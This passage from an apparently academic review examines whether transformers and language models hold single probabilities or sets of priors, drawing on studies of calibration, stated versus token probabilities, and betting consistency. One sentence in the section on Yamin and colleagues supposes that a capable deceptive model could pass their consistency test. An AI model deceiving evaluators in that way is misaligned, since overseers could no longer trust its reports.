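Some networks represent several distributions separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five processes running in parallel, with each token encoding the outputs of all five. A joint posterior over the five would vary in 242 dimensions, but separate posteriors need only 10. The activations settled into about 10 dimensions, with each process in its own subspace. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports similar separate representations for agents that interact, and interventions indicate that the network uses them. However, these distributions cover different things and together make up one joint distribution,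 whereas a set of priors would have to contain competing distributions over the same thing.

*Beliefs in feedback* also gives a reason to be careful with high probe scores. In one experiment, probes recovered both agents' belief states with an R² of at least 0.83 before training began.

### Priors conveyed by the prompt

A prior-fitted network normally has one prior, which comes from its training data. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) trains transformers whose prior a user can change through the prompt. The prompt begins with 20 example datasets of 50 points each, all from different tasks drawn from the same prior. The target dataset follows, marked to distinguish it from the examples.

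For coins, the example datasets might be flips of 20 other coins from the same factory. If each of those coins lands heads about 20% or 80% of the time, the two-point prior predicts the next coin better than the uniform prior. With 256 flips of each coin, the examples would favour the two-point prior by an expected 20 × 2.29 ≈ 46 bits. After 5 heads in 32 flips of the target coin, the network should then predict heads with probability almost exactly 0.2. Without the examples, an equal mixture of the two priors would give 0.193.

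To train the network, Zhu and colleagues first drew a parameter λ, which fixes the prior for one sequence, from a distribution p(λ) that stayed the same throughout training. They then drew the tasks from that prior and the data from the tasks. The ideal prediction is

p(next output | examples, target data) ∝ ∫ p(λ) p(examples | λ) p(target data, next output | λ) dλ

In linear regression, λ was the centre of a normal prior over the coefficients and lay between −8 and 8. The network's predictions were very close to those of a Bayesian calculation that had the same examples and also had to infer λ. The examples mattered most when target data were scarce. In a classification problem, a network without examples could not match the exact prediction with five target points but nearly matched it with 20.

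Zhu and colleagues tested whether the network pooled all the data, as if the example datasets came from the target task. They kept the target data fixed and changed only the examples. The network's predictions were much closer to those of a reasoner who knew the correct prior than to those of one who pooled the data.

This is still a single prior, even though one network can predict from any of a range of priors. The formula contains one prior over priors, and the example datasets are evidence that changes the weights within it. For any one prompt, the network gives one distribution, averaged over λ by posterior weights. A user could put several different groups of examples in front of the same target data and keep all the answers, but the set would then be part of the user's procedure, since no single run of the network would contain it.

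A single prior over priors also describes these networks only approximately. When the true prior lay outside the training range and target data were scarce, the network did better than the Bayesian calculation, which was restricted to that range. Another network was trained with at most 10 example datasets, and its average KL divergence from the exact prediction rose from 0.0014 with 10 datasets to between 0.02 and 0.03 with 15 or 20, although more examples should have helped. Neither result suggests that the networks hold several separate distributions.

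### Answers that vary with order and wording

A language model can give different probabilities when someone reorders the same examples or rephrases the same question. One could treat the range from the lowest to the highest of these probabilities as the model's interval.

Variation in a model's predictions across prompts could reasonably be a sign that it holds a set of priors. If the evidence does not settle which prior to use, small features of the prompt may tip the model toward one or another. Similarly, a person with a credal set who has to name a single number might choose differently on different days, and nothing in the set would make one choice better than the rest. On this view, the variation reflects an unsettled choice among priors, and averaging the predictions discards information about the model's uncertainty.

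The case for a set of priors is weak for reordered coin flips. Every prior over a fixed bias gives the same prediction whatever order the flips come in, so a credal set of such priors gives the same interval for every order. Order could determine which prior in the set the model reports from, but then the model's predictions within each ordering should follow that prior's updates. The discounting of older flips that Gupta and colleagues measured does not fit this, because no prior over a fixed bias discounts older flips.

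Another test is whether the spread of predictions narrows as flips accumulate, as the interval of the imprecise beta model does. A predictor with the discount factor fitted to Llama-3.1-8B effectively uses only the last few flips. If 5 in every 32 flips were heads, its predictions across random orderings of a long sequence would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, and adding more flips would not reduce it. Such variation results from discounting older flips and is little indication of how much evidence the model has.

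Predictions that converge as examples accumulate would not by themselves prove that a network holds a set of priors either. Zhu and colleagues drew new example datasets from the same prior and measured the average KL divergence between the resulting predictions. It fell from 0.0074 with one example dataset to 0.0009 with 30. But because each draw provides different evidence, an ideal reasoner with one prior would also give different answers that converge in the same way. With 20 example datasets, drawing new ones led to a divergence of 0.0014, while reordering the same ones led to only 0.0002. Similarly, Aswadi and colleagues recovered a spread of biases by having a network continue a sequence many times, but that spread is the width of a single posterior.

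Changes in wording are harder to interpret because wording can carry information. A question about "a coin from a magic shop" should get a different answer from one about "a coin", and even a subtle change of phrasing may suggest a different kind of document. But if two wordings plainly describe the same event, every member of a credal set assigns them the same probability, and a difference between the answers is an error.

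An experiment based on the two coins from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy could favour indecision over error as the explanation for varying answers. A researcher could ask a model about a coin with a long balanced record and about one that nobody has tossed, using the same set of wordings for each. If the answers stayed close to 0.5 for the tested coin and varied widely for the untested one, the variation would at least track a lack of evidence. If they varied equally for both, error would be the better explanation. Even the first result would not satisfy the criterion, because the model gives one answer per run and nothing it does in that run depends on the answers it would have given to other wordings.

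### Ensembles and networks that output sets

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Users average the networks' predictions, but could keep them separate instead. If the networks all train on data from the same prior, however, they have the same ideal predictions. After 5 heads in 32 flips, perfectly trained coin networks would agree exactly, however little the flips reveal about the bias. Disagreement in a real ensemble is useful because it shows where training left the networks' predictions undetermined, for example on unusual inputs, but it is not disagreement between priors.

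A set of priors is easy to build from ordinary predictors trained on different priors. If someone ran Feder and Urbanke's two coin networks on the same flips and reported the lower and upper predictions, the pair would satisfy the criterion, at least on the kinds of sequence where each network matches its prior.

Caprio and colleagues use a set of priors in a single method, which updates each combination of prior and likelihood separately. This also meets the criterion, with two qualifications. The priors are over a neural network's weights, so the training data updates them, but examples in a later input do not. The posteriors are approximations, because exact ones are too hard to calculate.

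Other designs produce a set of predictions without using different priors. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) attach five small prediction heads to one language model. Each head estimates the probability of a concept, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and the lowest and highest estimates form an interval. The heads learn from the same labels and differ only in technical settings. The system classifies a text using the mean of the five estimates, an average with fixed weights. It uses the disagreement between heads separately, to flag the kinds of case for which the designers should collect more data. With one small language model, the rank correlation between this disagreement and actual errors was 0.25 for restaurant reviews and 0.09 for emotion labels. The correlations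 for a conventional ensemble were 0.20 and 0.06, so disagreement between the heads was a somewhat better but still weak warning of errors.

Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, train a network on labels that are sets of probability distributions. Suppose 70% of annotators call an image a cat, 20% a dog and 10% a fox. The method keeps only the constraint that "cat" has a probability of at least 0.7, and the label is the set of all distributions that satisfy it. One head of the network learns to minimize its loss under the least favourable of these distributions, and a second head does the same under the most favourable. The output is the set of all weighted averages of the two heads' predictions, and a user who needs a single answer can take the midpoint. Wang and Chau report a good balance of accuracy, calibration and ability to flag doubtful cases compared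 with competing methods.

If a network were flexible enough to fit each image separately, its pessimistic head would learn to give cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the highest-entropy distribution in the set. Its optimistic head would learn to give cat a probability of 1. The gap between the two probabilities for cat would be 0.3, the probability that the labelling rule left open, even if the other 30% of annotators had all said "dog". A real network has to generalize across images, so its gap on a new image is a learned estimate of the width that the designers' rule would assign.

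| System | How members differ | Evidence that updates them | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coin networks | Training prior | Flips in the context | None specified |
| Caprio and colleagues | Prior and likelihood | Training data | Outcome with the highest lower probability |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Technical settings | Training data | Mean of five heads |
| Wang and Chau | Worst-case or best-case loss | Training data | Midpoint of two heads |

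In all of these systems, people decided that there would be a set of priors and how it would form. Caprio and colleagues say that theirs captures "the ambiguity the designer faces" in choosing a prior and a likelihood. Researchers also choose the prior on which they train a prior-fitted network, yet it is natural to call that prior the network's own once it governs the predictions. By the same standard, a set belongs to a system, and not just to its designer, if the system's outputs depend on it.

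It would be more surprising if a network developed a set of priors without such a design. Training on log loss with a single output rewards the network for weighting rival predictions by how well they have done so far, which turns the set into a mixture. To keep the predictions separate through to the output, the network needs something that ordinary next-token training doesn't provide, such as separate heads with different losses or a reward for choices that depend on the whole range of predictions.

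## Token probabilities and stated probabilities in language models

A coin network can express uncertainty only through the probability it gives to the next flip, but a language model can also write about its uncertainty. When asked about an untossed coin, a model might answer "50%" or "somewhere between 30% and 70%". The second answer looks like a report of a credal set, but it is also a string of tokens, and the model gave each token a single probability before writing it.

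### Three kinds of probability

Suppose someone asks a model who the first US president was, and its possible replies have these probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "George Washington" | 0.50 |
| "Washington" | 0.30 |
| "The first president was George Washington" | 0.13 |
| "John Adams" | 0.04 |
| Anything else | 0.03 |

The probability of each reply is the product of its token-level probabilities, meaning the probability of each token given the text before it. The probabilities in the first three rows add up to 0.93, which is the probability of the event that the reply names Washington. If the person then asks how sure the model is and it writes "99%", that number is a verbalized probability. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls such a number "a separate observable channel". It need not equal 0.93. It also varies between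 replies. For example, the model might write "99%" with probability 0.6 and "95%" with probability 0.4.

The 0.93 is the probability that the model will name Washington, which differs from the probability that Washington was the first president. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) points out that a language model outputs a distribution over its vocabulary, so its token probabilities must be converted before they can be used as probabilities of events.

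The two can still agree on average. A predictor is calibrated if the outcomes to which it gives a probability of 0.7 occur 70% of the time. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), base models, which are trained only to predict text, are usually calibrated for the next token. They can also be calibrated for the meaning of their answers, so that when 70% of the sampled answers to a question agree in meaning, that shared answer is right about 70% of the time. The paper's theory predicts this when a base model can estimate, before it starts writing, how probable each meaning is. That is presumably easier for a short factual answer than for one that takes several steps to work out.

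### A prior over text is not a belief about the world

Suppose 60% of people who discuss Ellsberg's urns online prefer to bet on the urn with the known ratio. Given the start of a post about the urns, a Bayesian predictor with a single prior over text should continue it with that preference 60% of the time. Most of its continuations would express ambiguity aversion, even though they all come from one distribution and the predictor has not chosen a bet. The same predictor should sometimes state a probability as "between 30% and 70%", because some people do.

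A text predictor should also reproduce errors. If a third of the writers on a forum name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the predictor should give "Sydney" a probability of about one third when predicting that forum's text, even if every atlas in its training data lists Canberra.

Language models reproduce much of the vagueness in how people talk about probability. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to translate eleven expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions as people do, and their estimates differed most for "possible", which people also interpret inconsistently. The models put it at about 51 on average, compared with about 37 in earlier studies of people. The average values for "likely" and "unlikely", which should add up to 100 if the words are exact opposites, fell 4 points short for models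 and 15 for people. A model that calls an outcome "possible" may therefore be following ordinary usage, so the word is poor evidence that the model holds a range of probabilities.

But predicting text well often requires information about the world. For example, a model can predict weather reports better if it can forecast the weather. Later training can also reward correct answers over typical ones, which could bring a model's stated probabilities closer to beliefs about the world. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have them, the experiments meant to measure them may generally give wrong values.

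### Early comparisons of the two readings

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied token probabilities in base models with up to 52 billion parameters. When questions came with lettered answer options, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. The format mattered because it gave each answer a single token. Without the list, a model would divide its probability between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". However, replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

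Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers. They showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability of the token for "true". The probability of a reply then serves as the probability that the proposed answer is true. These probabilities were reasonably calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples but poorly calibrated without them.

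Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer, made token probabilities too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this by raising the temperature to 2.5, which divides the log-odds between any two tokens by 2.5. With two options, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.76.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) found that the probabilities stated by models with RLHF were often better calibrated than confidence estimated from repeated sampling. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the difference between each group's confidence and its accuracy. On trivia questions, GPT-4's error was 0.078 with repeated sampling and 0.024 with stated probabilities. On science questions, stating a probability reduced the error only from 0.219 to 0.201, but listing four guesses with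 a probability for each reduced it to 0.056. However, Claude 1's stated probabilities were less well calibrated than its sampled ones on the science questions, and the results for Llama 2 were mixed.

Tian and colleagues could not get token probabilities from many of these models, so they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. That share estimates the probability that the model gives an answer with a certain meaning. Studies that score the tokens of one particular wording measure the probability of that wording instead, and this difference may explain part of the disagreement about which reading is better.

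### How the prompt changes the winner

A chat model given only the question about the first president will probably begin its reply with "The first president of the United States was", so "George Washington" is an improbable way to start, however well the model has learned the fact. If the prompt asks for only a short guess, the same two words become a very probable start.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the token probabilities of a model's answer depend on the text before it. They tested five open models on four sets of questions. For each question, they held fixed the model's answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on whether the answer was correct, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probabilities. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Averaged over the 20 combinations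 of model and question set, this score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

The prompt also changed how well the token score separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Text before the answer | Average AUROC of token score |
|---|---|
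| Question with the label "Answer:" | 0.568 |
| Same, with the label moved to the start of the reply | 0.549 |
| Request for a short guess | 0.721 |
| Request for a guess and its probability | 0.757 |

The AUROC of the models' stated confidence was 0.702 throughout. The token score ranked answers worse than stated confidence when read after a bare question, but better when read after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the score that ranked answers better changed, by more than chance could explain. Most of the shift came from the instruction, and moving the label made little difference. When the models chose between lettered options, the score with the higher AUROC never changed, which supports Kadavath and colleagues' preference for that format.

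Stated confidence depends on wording too. Kim and Kang gave models two accepted spellings of the same correct answer, and the models' confidence was on average 0.114 higher for the standard spelling. Their confidence in the standard spelling was only 0.056 higher than in a plausible wrong answer to the same question. A prior over facts estimated from either reading would therefore partly reflect the effect of the prompt.

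### How a model computes its stated confidence

A model's stated probability could simply be a readout of token probabilities it has already calculated. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests this mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's own answer, followed by a line break and a request for a confidence rating. A transformer processes each position using only the text up to that point, so its computation at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

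They nevertheless found a confidence signal there. Pushing the activations at the line break in a direction typical of high-confidence answers raised the stated confidence, and pushing them in the opposite direction lowered it. The same intervention one token later had no effect. When they copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

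Kumaran and colleagues traced the signal further by blocking the final position, where the network produces the rating, from attending to other parts of the prompt. Blocking the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. Blocking the line break changed it in about 21%. Information about the answer therefore seems to collect at the line break first, and the network retrieves it from there when it writes the rating. The effects are partial, and Kumaran and colleagues expect other pathways to contribute.

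Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures based on the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions at the position that generates the answer's first word did not affect stated confidence. They conclude that the network evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from generating the answer.

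The average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. The two can disagree because predicting which words come next and judging whether an answer is right are partly different computations. Their disagreement is therefore not evidence of a credal set.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Comparing two readings leaves open whether either describes how a model acts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number for each case can predict a model's answers to many different questions about it. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

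- In the medical domain, the event was that a patient has chronic kidney disease, and the model saw a short health profile.
- In Werewolf, a party game in which players with secret roles try to deceive each other, the event was that a particular player is a werewolf.
- In the scientific domain, the event was that one version of a survey experiment produces a higher average response than another.

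Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how probable the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, for example whether to screen the patient. The other twelve specified when to act: four gave a probability threshold, four offered a bet, and four stated how bad one possible error was relative to the other.

A bet that wins *r* points if an event occurs and loses 1 point otherwise is worth accepting when the event's probability is above 1/(*r* + 1). The same threshold applies to screening when missing a sick patient is *r* times as bad as screening a healthy one. Smolin and Wilder used *r* = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A reasoner who gives a patient a 15% chance of kidney disease should therefore accept at the 10% and 5% thresholds and decline at the other two, whether the choice is presented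 as a bet or as a screening decision.

Their statistical model assigns each case one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. For each yes/no question,

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where α and β are fixed for that question and β is positive, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more probable. The stated probability varies randomly around *z*. After fitting the model on some cases, Smolin and Wilder took new ones, inferred *z* from the answers about probability and predicted the decisions. They also did the reverse.

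For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They stayed accurate for formats and domains left out of the fitting. Weaker models were much less predictable.

In the best models, inferring *z* from a single stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that came from using all the other answers. Smolin and Wilder also fitted a version with two hidden numbers per case, and its predictions were nearly identical to those of the version with one hidden number in all 27 combinations of model and domain.

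### What the result implies about intervals

An interval takes two numbers to describe, so if a second number doesn't improve the predictions, that is evidence against interval-valued belief. Suppose a model's credal set gives one patient a probability of disease between 0.15 and 0.45 and another patient a probability between 0.28 and 0.32. If the model states the midpoint, it says 30% for both. If it bets by the worst case, it accepts the bet with *r* = 4 for the second patient, whose lower probability is above 20%, and declines it for the first. A single number per patient could not predict both the statements and the bets.

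A second number helps only if the interval's width varies between cases with similar midpoints. If every patient with a midpoint of 30% had the same interval, the midpoint would determine both ends, and the fitted α for each question would absorb the effect on the bets. The kidney cases list much the same facts about every patient, so the amount of evidence may not vary enough for a fair test. The Werewolf cases are probably better, because a transcript can stop early or late in a game.

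Every bet also won only if the event occurred. The worst case for such a bet is the lower probability, so a worst-case reasoner with the interval from 0.15 to 0.45 accepts and declines the same bets as one who is sure that the probability is 0.15. A bet against the event would distinguish the two. Suppose it wins 1 point if the patient is healthy and loses 2 if the patient is sick. At a probability of 0.15, its expected value is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 points, so the second reasoner accepts. The worst-case reasoner evaluates it at 0.45, gets 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, and declines. Many reasoners with sets of probabilities are distinguished by their refusal to bet either for or against an event, but the experiment could not detect this because it offered only bets for the event.

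The questions about how bad each error is provide an indirect check on the upper end of the interval. With *r* = 4, the worst-case expected loss for the first patient is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 with screening and 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 without it. A worst-case reasoner therefore screens this patient but declines the matching bet, and in general needs a higher probability to bet than to screen. Smolin and Wilder often found this pattern in weaker models, but dislike of risk or trouble following the instructions could explain it equally well. The pattern was largely absent in the strongest models, which is some evidence that they do not combine wide intervals with a worst-case rule. Under Levi's rule, which permits any choice that is best under some prior in the set, a reasoner might choose differently each time, and this variation would appear as noise in the one-number model.

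The best current models therefore behave in these tasks much as if they had one probability for each event. The result covers yes/no events one at a time, so it does not show that the probabilities for different events are consistent with each other, as a single prior would require.

### Different reasoning, different beliefs

The probability underlying a model's answers can change from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write out their reasoning five times for each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five stated probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a case's stated probabilities.

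Decisions also varied with the reasoning. Probabilities stated after the same reasoning usually predicted a run's decisions better than probabilities stated after different reasoning about the same case. Even after different reasoning, the stated probabilities predicted decisions better than chance, so the runs had something in common.

Each run appears to act on its own number, so the range across runs is not the model's own probability interval. The same is true of answers that vary with wording. Reasoning adds no new facts about the patient, and an ideal Bayesian with unlimited computing power would already have drawn every conclusion from the profile. The variation therefore looks more like error in a difficult calculation than like a choice among priors.

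### Whether stated probabilities contain what a model uses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used a stricter test of stated probabilities. They asked models how probable a diagnosis was and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contains everything the model used, someone who knows that probability should not be able to predict the true diagnosis any better by also learning the decision.

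The decision contained extra information in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset, though often only a little. Adding it reduced the squared error of predictions by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The use of separate conversations for the two halves of the test may explain part of the result. If each conversation reaches a slightly different estimate, as in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the decision acts as a second noisy measurement and improves the prediction even when the model has a single probability within each conversation.

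A second requirement is that higher stated probabilities move choices toward the diagnosis. Only one combination, Llama 4 Scout on a model of childhood fever, clearly violated it.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some approximately rational agent who holds the stated probability. The model itself may not hold that probability, since a sufficiently capable deceptive model could also pass. Passing would not rule out ambiguity aversion either, because some of these agents have one probability for the event but are unsure which utility function to use, and judge each option by its worst case across several.

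Yamin and colleagues also applied a version of the marginalization check to the stated probabilities. They compared a patient's overall probability of disease with the weighted average of the probabilities given each possible value of some further fact. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of an ordinary statistical predictor, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check. A stated probability can therefore guide a model's choices about a case even if the model's probabilities are not consistent with one another.

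### A statement and its negation

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested more directly whether models' probabilities obey the axioms of probability. Each of their 160 items had exactly one correct label out of three. In most items the question was whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. They asked about each label separately, in the forms "is it X", "is it not X" and "is it Y or Z", where Y and Z are the other two labels. The first two probabilities should add up to one, and the last two should be equal.

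They compared two readings of Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a model that its developer trained to output probabilities instead of text:

| Reading | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 1.05 |
| Qwen, probability of the first token | 0.293 | 0.74 |

Qwen's first-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", though the two should sum to 1. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from how the probability is read, because the model's stated probabilities erred in the opposite direction.

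A defender of credal sets could read the first-token figures as lower probabilities, which can add up to less than one for an event and its negation. The probability of entailment would then lie between 0.11 and 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. The sums were also further from one on items about which people disagreed more, as they might be if the intervals were wider for harder questions.

The results for the other questions contradict this reading. Because the labels are mutually exclusive, the lower probability of "Y or Z" in any credal set is at least the sum of the lower probabilities of Y and Z. Qwen's first-token probabilities averaged 0.24 for a single label, so they should have averaged at least 0.48 for "Y or Z", but they averaged 0.43. They averaged 0.50 for "Not X", which is the same event as "Y or Z" and should have the same lower probability.

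Treating the first-token figures as lower probabilities and the stated ones as upper probabilities does not work either. The first-token average of 0.50 for "not X" would then imply an average upper probability of 0.50 for a single label, but Qwen's stated probabilities for single labels averaged 0.34.
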